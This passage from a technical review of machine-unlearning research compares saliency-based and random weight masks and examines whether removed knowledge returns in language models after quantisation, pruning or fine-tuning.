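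The measurements also differ. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero with all of Habbati and colleagues' main masks, so it couldn't distinguish between the masks. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues instead measured the distance from a retrained model, which can reveal a difference when the edit forgets too little. But their forget-set comparison uses only the model's answers. DEL might match a retrained model's accuracy more closely and still leave the data recoverable from internal features.

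An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by applying each mask to both kinds of edit, with the same model and forget set, and measuring the model's answers and internal features in each case.

### From image classifiers to language models

If the kind of edit explains how much the scores matter, they should matter less for language-model edits that use a forget loss, such as gradient ascent or NPO, and more for edits that delete, shrink or restore weights. Random masks often do about as well as WAGLE's on TOFU, which fits this prediction. But the evidence from image classifiers is a weak guide to language models.

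ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and gives each image one label from a fixed list. An image class has a clear boundary, but hazardous biology shares words, facts and reasoning with ordinary biology, so it may be harder to remove without damaging other knowledge. In that case, a good mask would matter more. Habbati and colleagues tested no transformers, and they note that gradients may be distributed differently in larger models.

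The training algorithm could also matter. Habbati and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, which barely moves weights with small slopes. Freezing the half with the smallest slopes therefore changes little, so it is unsurprising that training with SalUn's mask gave similar results to training without a mask. With AdamW, the usual choice for language models, freezing those weights could have a larger effect, as it may have done for WAGLE.

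Habbati and colleagues' equivalence tests also measured only how much of the forgotten class remained, not how well the model kept its other abilities. Choosing weights by saliency score could still limit damage to those abilities, even if it removes the class no better than choosing weights at random.

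## Testing selection on models whose storage location is known

A saliency mask can fail to beat a random one either because it contains the wrong weights or because choosing the right ones doesn't help. Experiments on ordinary models can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows which weights in them hold the knowledge.

Two attribution methods can agree without either finding where a network stores its knowledge. The SalUn and Fisher masks that Habbati and colleagues compared shared more than 90% of their weights, but that overlap doesn't show that either mask found where the network stored the class. Boglioni and colleagues call checking one attribution method against another circular. Some researchers therefore choose certain weights in advance, freeze the others and train the model on new facts, so only the chosen weights can store them. They can then test whether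 a score finds those weights and, separately, whether an edit works better there.

Doubts about the second point go back to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). The paper found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits to facts worked. Adding a measure of where the model stored each fact raised this only to 94.8%.

### Finding planted sentences

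Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested whether planted text can be found at all. They used 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked 1% or 0.1% of the model's value vectors at random and trained only those until the model had memorised the sentence. A value vector holds the outgoing weights of one MLP neuron. If neuron $i$ fires with strength $m_i$ and has value vector $v_i$, the output of the MLP is

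$$\sum_i m_i v_i$$

All five search methods did much better than chance. Hard Concrete, a pruning method, did best. It freezes the weights and trains a switch for each neuron, turning off as many neurons as it can while the model still reproduces the sentence. When 0.1% of the vectors held the sentence, the method's top 0.5% included more than 80% of those vectors in three of the four models.

A brute-force method that removed one neuron at a time and measured the effect did worse than the pruning methods. The brute-force method resembles the oracle that Molchanov and colleagues used as the standard for pruning scores. Chang and colleagues think the pruning methods did better because they learn to mask many neurons together, whereas the other methods score each neuron separately.

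### Editing the true region or another one

Lee and colleagues tested whether knowing the location improves unlearning. They began without planting knowledge in a known location. They trained two models on all of TOFU, then made them forget 10% of it by applying NPO to a tenth of their value vectors. They compared three methods of choosing those vectors. Activations multiplies how strongly a neuron fires by the length of its value vector. MemFlex selects vectors with large forget gradients that point in a different direction from the retain gradients. The third method averages WAGLE's scores over each vector. In the table, higher is better for both AUES, which measures retention over the whole course of forgetting, and MU95, which measures forgetting at 95% of the original utility.

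| Selection | Llama-3.1-8B: AUES | MU95 | OLMo-2-7B: AUES | MU95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random selection came first in every column, although its AUES lead over WAGLE on Llama is smaller than the spread between random masks. The researchers adjusted the learning rate until each edit removed nearly all of the forget set, and random vectors needed six times the rate of vectors chosen by WAGLE or Activations. This suggests that the scores did find vectors with a strong effect on the forget set, but didn't help because changing those vectors also damaged the retained answers.

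Averaging WAGLE's signed scores over a vector could let positive and negative scores cancel, which doesn't happen in the original method. Lee and colleagues therefore also ran the original version on Llama, selecting 80% of individual weights. WAGLE scored 0.532 on AUES and −13.54 on MU95, compared with 0.536 and −11.40 for random weights. WAGLE's AUES was 0.005 higher than random selection's when they selected only 5% of the vectors and when they replaced NPO with RMU, but its MU95 was lower both times.

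The planted experiment removes the score from the comparison:

1. Train a model on TOFU's retain set, using all its weights. This model has never seen the forget set, so it is the ideal result of unlearning.
2. Pick 10% of the value vectors at random and train only those on the forget set.
3. Unlearn the forget set by editing only those vectors (the true region), or by editing an equal number of random vectors outside them.

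The researchers used five random seeds and four unlearning objectives, including DPO, which trains the model to prefer an "I don't know" reply to its original answer.

| Model and objective | AUES, other region | AUES, true region | MU95, other region | MU95, true region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | −10.33 | −10.00 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | −9.45 | −8.56 |
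| Llama, DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | −13.26 | −13.60 |
| Llama, RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | −13.75 | −13.64 |
| OLMo, WGA | 0.609 | 0.605 | −13.88 | −13.77 |
| OLMo, NPO | 0.638 | 0.639 | −14.19 | −14.33 |
| OLMo, DPO | 0.561 | 0.568 | −13.62 | −13.52 |
| OLMo, RMU | 0.437 | 0.439 | −12.95 | −13.62 |

The true region did better in 9 of the 16 comparisons, about what chance would give, and every p-value was above 0.3. In a rough equivalence test using the published averages, the 90% intervals for the difference in AUES all stay within about 0.03 of zero. Random selection's lead over the three scoring methods on OLMo was larger, at 0.04 to 0.07.

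The MU95 results are less certain. With WGA on Llama, the interval runs from about −1.0 to 1.6. With NPO on Llama, the true region led by 0.89 on average, and the average absolute difference was 0.90, so the true region must have led with nearly every seed. With NPO on OLMo, the other region led just as consistently, but by only 0.14. Location may therefore matter a little for some combinations of model and objective, without giving a general advantage.

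The researchers considered whether the four objectives were responsible, since each can be met in many ways. They replaced them with a more direct objective, matching each MLP's output to that of the model never trained on the forget set. Editing the other region reproduced those outputs about as well as editing the true region.

The MLP formula shows how this can happen. Suppose planting a fact raised one entry of $v_1$ by 0.3, and neuron 1 fires with strength 2 on that fact, which adds 0.6 to the output. If neuron 2 fires with strength 3 on the same fact, lowering the matching entry of $v_2$ by 0.2 cancels the 0.6 but leaves the change to $v_1$ in the model. This would disturb retained text on which neuron 2 fires and neuron 1 doesn't. But a tenth of Llama's value vectors is about 1,400 per layer, so training can search for a combination of changes that cancels the planted fact and has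 little effect on other text.

A smaller test used LUME, a set of invented personal records. With NPO and three seeds, AUES was 0.482 for the true region and 0.473 for the other region (p = 0.44). Lee and colleagues edited only value vectors in all of these planted tests, so the results don't cover attention layers. They also note that a model might behave differently if all its weights had been trained on the forget set.

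### Planting personal details in scattered weights

Boglioni and colleagues planted knowledge in individual weights instead of whole vectors. Their testbed, LACUNA, consists of two OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights in the attention and MLP layers. Training text about a person updated only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text mixed into the same training updated all the weights. Three groups formed the forget set and three the retain set, so the details to be forgotten occupied 15% of the attention and MLP weights and the details to be retained occupied a different 15%. The models could not reliably memorise the details when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights.

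After unlearning, the researchers checked which weights had changed. Their location score is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight shows more sign of editing than a randomly chosen weight elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. They tried several measures of editing, such as the size of the change and whether it reversed the change made by planting, and used each method's highest score.

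They tested three existing methods. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, trains all the weights. AlphaEdit changes a few MLP layers while trying to keep the model's outputs on other facts fixed. MemFlex, in its original form, selects whole modules. For comparison, they also tested OracleGrad, which received the true forget mask and used gradient difference on only the weights in that mask. The table shows results for email addresses. "Still recalled" is the percentage of tokens in the forgotten addresses that the model still got right.

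| Method | Location score, 1B | Still recalled, 1B (%) | MMLU change, 1B (points) | Location score, 7B | Still recalled, 7B (%) | MMLU change, 7B (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | +0.1 | 0.500 | 37.1 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | −1.5 | 0.500 | 1.6 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | −1.8 | 0.512 | 9.8 | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | −1.2 | 0.911 | 1.6 | −1.5 |

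OracleGrad has a high location score because it could only change weights inside the mask. The score may fall short of 1 because some planted weights never changed. The MMLU results are more useful for judging the edit. On the larger model, SimNPO lowered MMLU by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of detail, while OracleGrad lowered it by at most 1.5.

The scores of 0.500 are weaker evidence against the methods than they seem, because the planted weights are scattered at random. Every module contains about the same share of them, so a method that selects whole modules can't beat chance through its choice of modules. Boglioni and colleagues also looked for precision within the edited modules and found none. But they didn't test any method that scores individual weights, such as SalUn or WAGLE, so their results don't show whether those scores could find the planted details.

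To test whether removal lasted, the researchers fine-tuned each edited model on other people's details and prompted it repeatedly for the removed ones. Models edited with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many email addresses, those edited with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those edited with OracleGrad leaked the fewest. SimNPO prevented leaks of phone numbers and driver's licences as well as OracleGrad did, even though SimNPO's location score was near chance. The larger model leaked no phone numbers after editing with MemFlex.

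OracleGrad and SimNPO also differ in their objectives, not just their masks, and the paper doesn't report gradient difference with a random mask of the same size. Some of OracleGrad's success could come from the objective, or from changing only 15% of the weights, rather than from which weights it changes.

### When the location doesn't name the better edit

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, planted invented facts in either Qwen2.5-7B's own weights or a LoRA adapter. A storage score identified where a fact was stored with an AUC of 0.981. They then unlearned 36 facts with NPO, editing each place in turn with about six million trainable weights. Editing the place where the fact was stored worked better for only 17 of the 36.

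The figure of 17 is weaker evidence about location than it seems, because editing the adapter worked better for 35 of the 36 facts. If half the facts were stored in the adapter, as the paper's 18 pairs suggest, the better edit had to match the storage location for either 17 or 19 facts, however well the score located them. The experiment shows that the kind of weight being edited can matter more than where the fact is stored, but not that location is useless for choosing among weights of the same kind, which is what a saliency mask is used for.

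### The Intervention Score

Qian and colleagues conclude that a score should predict the effect of the edit rather than the location of the knowledge. Their Intervention Score applies the slope term from the pruning expansion to the first step of the actual unlearning run.

Let $u$ be the direction of that step, so that unlearning changes the weights by $-\eta u$. If only the weights in group $G$ may change, the loss on a set of examples $q$ changes by about

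$$-\eta \sum_{i \in G} g_{q,i}\, u_i$$

where $g_{q,i}$ is the slope for weight $i$ on that set. Dropping the step size gives the predicted effect of the group:

$$e_{G,q} = -\sum_{i \in G} g_{q,i}\, u_i$$

A positive effect means that the loss rises. The method computes this effect on four sets: the forget set ($f$), the retain set ($r$), a set of protected abilities that the retain set doesn't cover ($p$), and neutral text ($n$). It takes the damage $D_G$ to be the larger of the retain and protected effects, or zero if neither is positive, and scores the group as

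$$s_G = \frac{e_{G,f} - D_G}{\epsilon + |e_{G,n}|}$$

The numerator is the predicted forgetting minus the predicted damage. The denominator lowers the score of groups that would change the model's behaviour on any text. The following example leaves out the small constant ε.

| Group | Forget | Retain | Protected | Neutral | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 3 |
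| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.06 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 6 |

Group 2 has the largest effect on the forget set but ranks last, because its damage to the retain set is three-quarters as large. Groups 1 and 3 have the same numerator, 0.06, because the formula does not count predicted improvements in other abilities. Group 3 ranks first because it has only half as much effect on neutral text.

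With gradient ascent, $u_i = -g_{f,i}$, so each weight's effect is $g_{f,i}^2$ on the forget set and $g_{f,i}\,g_{r,i}$ on the retain set. Ranking weights by the first term gives SalUn's ranking. The second term is the product in WAGLE's score, but here it keeps its sign and is subtracted in the numerator. In the earlier example, WAGLE ranked weight Q above weight P. Without the protected set, the numerator is 0.0099 for P, which has slopes of 0.1 on the forget set and 0.001 on the retain set, and 0 for Q, which has a slope of 0.05 on both, so P now ranks above Q.

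Like some earlier scores, this one ignores curvature. A tiny denominator can also give a high rank to a group that causes little forgetting. The score uses the plain gradient, while an optimiser such as AdamW rescales each weight's step.

The ranking depends on the objective, as intended. Equal-sized masks for NPO and SimNPO had a Jaccard index of 0.143, so they shared about a quarter of their weights.

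### Ten other ways to choose

Qian and colleagues compared their score with ten other ways of selecting value vectors. They tested the methods on a version of TOFU with Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, where they trained about six million weights, and on the 7B model from LACUNA. The final score is the amount of forgetting minus the damage to other abilities. The table shows how far each method scored above or below random selection, calculated from the published differences and averages.

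| Selection | TOFU, NPO | TOFU, SimNPO | LACUNA, NPO | LACUNA, SimNPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intervention Score, fixed mask | +0.003 | +0.002 | – | – |
| GRAIL | +0.003 | +0.006 | +0.51 | +0.55 |
| Relative Fisher | +0.001 | +0.008 | +0.26 | +0.57 |
| Activation patching | −0.025 | −0.091 | −0.02 | +0.28 |
| Storage | −0.028 | −0.155 | +0.73 | +0.45 |
| Activation-Down | −0.035 | −0.142 | +1.06 | +0.55 |
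| Activation | −0.036 | −0.148 | +1.07 | +0.55 |
| MemFlex | −0.090 | −0.203 | +1.27 | +0.71 |
| Projected Causal | −0.106 | −0.125 | +1.43 | +0.30 |
| WAGLE | −0.132 | −0.291 | +1.15 | +0.44 |

On TOFU, only GRAIL, relative Fisher (which compares Fisher scores on the forget and retain sets) and the new score beat random selection, and only by tiny margins. WAGLE came last with both objectives. This agrees with the results of Lee's team, who used the same benchmark but tested different models and selected a much smaller share of the weights.

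On LACUNA, random selection came last with SimNPO and next to last with NPO. For the fixed Intervention Score mask, the paper reports only an average over the two objectives, which was 1.12 above random. Every vector contains about the same share of planted weights, so the saliency scores can't have done well by choosing vectors with more of them. They may have chosen vectors with steeper slopes on the forget set, which would make the model forget more in the same number of steps. The higher final scores may therefore not reflect a better trade-off at equal forgetting.

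The best selection method also changed with the unlearning objective. On LACUNA, Projected Causal, which selects weights with a causal test, ranked first of the ten methods with NPO but eighth with SimNPO. Relative Fisher rose from eighth with NPO to second with SimNPO.

The full method adds a step called DIR-R, which can swap up to 10% of the selected vectors late in the run. If a short trial looks promising, DIR-R runs several swaps to the end and keeps the version with the highest final score. The original mask is one of the options, so DIR-R can't do worse than the fixed mask on that measure. The competing methods have no such selection step. With DIR-R, the new method led in 19 of 20 comparisons on TOFU, losing only to relative Fisher with SimNPO, by 0.0008. But the TOFU figures add together results from two separate sets of runs, so Qian and colleagues call them descriptive and don't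 treat them as paired comparisons.

The direct comparisons on LACUNA are paired, and the full method scored higher in all six, by 0.43 to 0.85 with NPO and by 0.50 to 0.57 with SimNPO. But the averages varied a lot between sets of runs. With NPO, Projected Causal scored 6.54 in the ten-method comparison and 5.76 in the direct one, where the full method scored 6.19.

Gradient difference gave a less favourable result. Averaged over all four types of personal detail, five of the eight competing methods scored higher than the full method, and Projected Causal led it by 7.1. Most of that gap came from birth cities. After seeing this, the researchers left birth cities out, which put their method ahead by 0.014, but a rerun with new seeds put it behind by 0.86. On driver's licences, the gap between the two methods ranged from 17.0 in one direction to 10.3 in the other, depending on the seed.

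### Why the planted experiments seem to disagree

Lee's team found no benefit from editing the true region, while OracleGrad's success suggests a large benefit. The results disagree partly because the experiments measured different things. Lee's team measured the trade-off between forgetting and retention, and didn't try to recover the forgotten facts. An edit elsewhere can cancel a planted change without undoing it, as in the example with two value vectors. The outputs would then look right, but later training might disturb the cancellation and bring the fact back.

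The email results on the larger LACUNA model fit this explanation. MemFlex matched OracleGrad on recall and MMLU with a location score of 0.500, so editing the true location showed no advantage until the models were fine-tuned further. The phone-number results show that edits in the wrong place sometimes last too.

The experiments also stored the retained knowledge differently. In the TOFU experiment, all the weights were trained on the retain set, including the vectors that later received the forget set, so editing the true region could still damage retained answers. In LACUNA, the retained details had their own weights, which OracleGrad couldn't edit. No mask could protect retained knowledge this way in a model where the same weights store both kinds of knowledge.

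The granularity of the planted region matters mostly for the location score. A method that picks whole vectors or modules could have found the region in the TOFU experiment, but not LACUNA's scattered weights. Low location scores in LACUNA therefore don't imply that the same methods would miss knowledge stored in whole neurons.

The TOFU experiment has the cleaner design, because its two edits differed only in which region they changed. It is good evidence that editing the true location doesn't improve the trade-off on that benchmark. The evidence that editing there makes removal last is weaker, because nobody has compared the true mask with a random one of equal size under the same objective and then tried to recover the facts.

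### Text that nobody planted

An ordinary model may not have a separate region for each piece of information it stores. Chang and colleagues tested this on passages that language models had memorised during ordinary training. They switched off the neurons that each method linked to one passage, then measured how many tokens the model still predicted correctly in that passage and in other memorised ones.

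In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons chosen by Hard Concrete lowered accuracy on the target passage by 57.7 points and on the other passages by 14.7 points. With neurons chosen by a gradient-based method, the drops were 32.3 and 4.9 points. Switching off random neurons made almost no difference to either. Both methods therefore found neurons that mattered to the target passage, but those neurons also mattered to other passages.

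In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons found for one mailing address also harmed the model's memory of other addresses, and there was similar overlap among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The search may have been imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for several related passages. If the neurons are shared, even a perfect search couldn't find a set that stores only one passage, and planted models make the task look easier than it is.

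## Checking whether the removed behaviour comes back

A model can stop giving an answer and still hold the knowledge behind it, as in the earlier example where a change to one value vector cancelled a fact stored in another. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, argue that most unlearning works this way, changing a few "cover layers" that block the unwanted output while the knowledge stays in other layers. They retrained edited models on some of the forgotten questions and tested them on the others. On questions about the years of historical events, gradient difference lowered LLaMA3-8B's accuracy from 63.2% to 25.9%, close to guessing, and the retraining raised it to 68.3%. The retraining questions didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so the knowledge must still have been in the model, though this doesn't show which layers held it.

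That test deliberately uses forgotten material. Removed knowledge can also return by accident after routine changes to a released model, such as storing its weights with fewer bits, pruning it or fine-tuning it on harmless data.

### Storing the weights with fewer bits

Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. The simplest version rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

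$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of bits and $\max|w|$ is the largest absolute value in a group of weights. If that value is 0.08, the step is 0.01 at 4 bits and 0.000625 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning raises a weight from 0.032 to 0.033. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.03, so the edit disappears. At 8 bits, they round to 0.0319 and 0.0331, so it survives.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on MUSE. The table shows how closely a model's continuations matched the text of the Harry Potter books, on a scale from 0 to 100. The KL penalty keeps predictions on the retain set close to the original model's.

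| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Never trained on the books | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

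Across the methods that protect the retain set, models at full precision kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and at 4 bits they kept 83%. Gradient ascent alone still suppressed that knowledge at 4 bits, but only because it had ruined the model, which also scored zero on the retain set.

Zhang and colleagues explain that unlearning methods change weights only slightly to avoid damage, so most weights round to the same values as before the edit. This is probably only part of the explanation. If weights are spread evenly between rounding points, a change of a tenth of the gap between points makes one weight in ten round to the next point. That weight moves by the full gap, so the average change stays the same. But 4-bit rounding also shifts every weight by up to half the gap, often much further than the edit did, and the edit may stop working once the weights around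 it have moved.

### Pruning the model

In *Sparsity-Aware Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested three unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B, with 10% of TOFU as the forget set. Besides NPO, they used UNDIAL, which trains the model to give less probability to the words it rated most likely, and SatImp, which gives more weight to important examples that the model hasn't yet forgotten. A combined score for forgetting and utility fell as they pruned more weights, whether by magnitude, SparseGPT or Wanda. The table gives the two parts of that score with half the weights pruned, and higher is better for both.

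| Method | Unpruned: forgetting | Utility | Magnitude: forgetting | Utility | SparseGPT: forgetting | Utility | Wanda: forgetting | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPO | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| UNDIAL | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| SatImp | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

NPO's rise from 0.74 to 0.79 means more forgetting, because the original model scores 0.06 on this measure and a model retrained without the forget set scores 0.72. The paper instead treats the rise as a sign that knowledge came back. Most of the fall in the combined score came from lost utility. Only UNDIAL forgot less after pruning, and only with SparseGPT and Wanda.

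The results on hazardous biology are better evidence that the removed behaviour comes back. Wang and colleagues used magnitude pruning to delete half the weights of Zephyr-7B, and again included gradient difference as a fourth method. The table also includes their remedy, Sparsity-Aware Unlearning (SAU).

| Method | Biology, unpruned (%) | Pruned (%) | Pruned, with SAU (%) | MMLU, unpruned (%) | Pruned (%) | Pruned, with SAU (%) |
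| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 35 | 29 | 43 | 35 | 42 |
| NPO | 27 | 35 | 31 | 44 | 38 | 42 |
| UNDIAL | 35 | 45 | 40 | 48 | 40 | 44 |
| SatImp | 26 | 33 | 29 | 54 | 47 | 50 |

Pruning usually makes a model worse at everything. Here the hazard score rose while general knowledge fell, which suggests that unlearning had only hidden some of the biology knowledge. But it is unclear which step came first, because the paper sometimes describes pruning an unlearned model and sometimes unlearning a pruned one. If pruning came first, the higher hazard scores would mean that pruned models are harder to edit, not that knowledge came back. The paper does give one clear example of revival: an unlearned model got an author's name wrong, then got it right after pruning.

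The paper's explanation is that unlearning spreads its changes over all the weights, so pruning removes some of the changes the edit relied on. But deleting an edited weight removes its original value as well as the edit. Knowledge should therefore come back only if the deleted weight was suppressing something stored elsewhere, as in the example with two value vectors. If the edit had removed the knowledge from the weights that stored it, pruning other weights would not bring it back.

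SAU avoids the problem by unlearning after pruning. It computes Fisher scores on the forget set and trains only the highest-scoring 30% of the surviving weights in each layer. It also multiplies the gradients of those weights to make up for the deleted ones:

$$1 + \alpha\,\frac{F_i}{\sum_{j \in S} F_j}\sum_{k \in P} F_k$$

where $S$ is the set of surviving weights in the layer, $P$ is the set of deleted ones, and α is 0.1. With NPO on TOFU and magnitude pruning, SAU raised utility from 0.31 to 0.39 and lowered the forgetting score from 0.79 to 0.74.

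The multiplier, as described, should do almost nothing, because Wang and colleagues trained with AdamW, which rescales each weight's step and so largely cancels a constant multiplier. Yet they report that adding it raised utility from 0.47 to 0.62 with gradient difference. Either the code differs from the description or the results vary a lot between runs. They also didn't try a random 30% of the surviving weights, so it is unclear whether the Fisher scores helped.

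### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless data can bring back what it forgot, an effect called benign relearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning (2026)* finds that the harmless text doesn't need to share a topic with the forget set, and that similar sentence structure matters more. A first-order estimate shows why. If the harmless data has gradient $g_b$ and the forget set has gradient $g_f$, one training step of size $\eta$ changes the forget loss by about

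$$-\eta\, g_b^\top g_f$$

When the gradients of the harmless text and the forget set point in similar directions, training on the harmless text also lowers the forget loss. The paper found that, in unlearned models, text with a structure similar to the forget set's produced gradients close to those of the forget set.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a related theory, in which unlearning makes the forgotten answers less likely but leaves the structure behind them intact. The theory covers only knowledge learned in fine-tuning, so it may not apply to hazardous biology that a model learned in pretraining.

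To check for benign relearning, a defender can fine-tune a copy of the edited model on ordinary data and repeat the forget-set tests. Low relearning may only mean that the model has become worse at learning anything. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, saw this happen when they trained models to resist simulated fine-tuning. To protect other abilities, they penalised each fine-tuned model when its predictions on the retain set differed from those of a reference copy. If the reference hadn't received the same fine-tuning, the penalty counteracted everything the model had just learned. Relearning stayed low, but the model learned new tasks less well than it did after ordinary unlearning.

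When Li, Tao and colleagues applied the same weight changes to both copies, benign relearning was 9.9 points lower on average, and accuracy on new tasks was 3.5 points higher, than with ordinary unlearning. A test for lasting removal should therefore also measure how well the edited model learns a new, harmless task.

### Undoing changes that forgetting doesn't need

In *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the damage from unlearning they could reverse without bringing back the removed knowledge. Their method, PTP-U, first edits three neighbouring layers, using Fisher information to find changes that disturb other outputs as little as possible. It then trains the model to match the original model's predictions on unrelated text.

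During this recovery stage, a limit on each forgotten fact stops it from returning. The limit applies to the difference between the answer's log-probability after the relevant question and after a similar question that leaves out the key relation. This difference must stay at least $\log 2$ below its original value. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the hazard score averaged over biology and computer security.

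| Version | Hazard score (%) | MMLU (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 60.0 | 68.4 |
| First stage only | 29.2 | 57.9 |
| Recovery with the limit | 29.0 | 63.8 |
| Recovery without the limit | 44.6 | 64.8 |

Recovery with the limit regained 5.9 of the 10.5 MMLU points lost in the first stage, and the hazard score hardly changed. Without the limit, MMLU rose by only one more point, but about half of the removed hazardous knowledge came back. Repairing a model's general abilities can therefore undo the unlearning, even if the repair uses no hazardous text.

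The study calls the reversible part "recoverable drift" and measured it in the model's outputs and internal activity. These measurements don't show what share of the weight changes was unnecessary, because the recovery stage may have restored general knowledge by making new changes instead of reversing old ones.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on harmless data for 32 steps. The version with the limit kept 70% of its forgetting quality, compared with 48% for the version without it. Some of this gap may have existed before the fine-tuning, since recovery without the limit had already brought back knowledge on the hazard test.

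### Does a small mask make removal last?

A smaller mask might make the removed behaviour less likely to return when the model's weights are rounded. Each weight in the mask moves further for the same amount of forgetting, and larger changes are more likely to survive rounding.

This argument applies to any small mask, including a random one. Random weights usually have smaller slopes on the forget set, so they have to move even further to produce the same forgetting. That would explain why they needed a higher learning rate in Lee and colleagues' TOFU experiment. Edits made with a random mask might therefore survive rounding at least as well as edits made with a scored one, though the larger changes could do more damage.

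Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, masks all but the modules with the largest gradients on the forget set and trains those at a learning rate ten times higher than before. With NPO and retain training, the 4-bit model's overlap with the Harry Potter text fell from 66.0 to 0.0, while its knowledge of the retain set fell from 53.2 to 43.2. The higher learning rate alone could explain why the removal lasted, and the main results don't include a comparison with randomly chosen modules trained at the same rate.

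*Forgetting Only What Matters* selects whole layers by the ratio of the forget gradient's size to the retain gradient's size. The table compares its method, FOM-UL, with SURE and NPO on Llama-3.2-1B, using overlap with the forgotten TOFU answers and utility on the retain set. Before unlearning, overlap was 58.0 and utility was 29.0.

| Method | Overlap, full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | Utility, full precision | 4 bits |
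| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPO with retain training | 20.6 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| SURE with NPO | 16.0 | 20.6 | 24.2 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| FOM-UL | 12.4 | 20.4 | 24.4 | 29.0 | 20.4 |

FOM-UL forgot the most at full precision, but its overlap nearly doubled at 4 bits, which left it level with SURE, though with slightly higher utility. The paper says FOM-UL resists rounding because it makes larger changes to the weights. It reports that 5.6% of these changes were at least half a rounding step, compared with 0.7% to 0.9% for two methods that edit the whole model. But it also reports a median change of 1.18 times half a step, which would put more than half of the changes above that size, so the two figures can't both describe the same set of weights.

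The choice of layers did matter at full precision. Editing four high-scoring layers lowered the overlap to 14.2, compared with 48.0 for four early layers. But early layers may be unusually poor places to edit, and the paper didn't test random layers or repeat this comparison after quantisation.

The evidence from retraining has similar gaps. Guo and colleagues choose blocks of layers with large forget gradients. They copy each chosen block from an unlearned model into the original model, freeze everything else and unlearn again, so that no cover layers can form around the block. On the historical-events dataset, after retraining on some of the forgotten questions, accuracy on the others was 36.0%, compared with 68.3% for ordinary gradient difference.

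Most of that improvement may come from putting blocks back into the original model, since leaving out this step turns the method into ordinary gradient difference. The researchers compared the blocks they chose with blocks near the input, blocks near the output and blocks spread evenly across the model, but not with randomly chosen blocks. In that comparison, they measured forgetting during unlearning, not after the retraining test.

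Their results don't show that smaller selections work better either. They divided the model into 4, 8, 16 or 32 blocks and edited different shares of them. After retraining, accuracy averaged 30% when they edited a quarter of the blocks, 44% for half and 25% for three-quarters. Individual results ranged from 15% to 50%, so the differences may be mostly noise.

The best evidence that location matters comes from models whose developers decided during training where to store the knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering (2025)* confined unwanted knowledge to chosen weights and then removed it. The model then needed 350 steps of fine-tuning on text that included the forget data to reach the loss of a model trained on everything. A model trained on strictly filtered data also needed 350 steps, while a model unlearned with RMU needed only 50. The leak tests on LACUNA also suggest that location matters,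 though they lacked a random mask. Neither result shows that a saliency score could find such weights in a finished model.

Quantisation can test the saliency scores without further training. A researcher could unlearn the behaviour in two models, one with a mask chosen by the scores and the other with a random mask of the same size, and match how well they forget at full precision. The researcher could then quantise both to 4 bits and compare their forget and retain scores. Pruning both models by the same rule would provide a second test.
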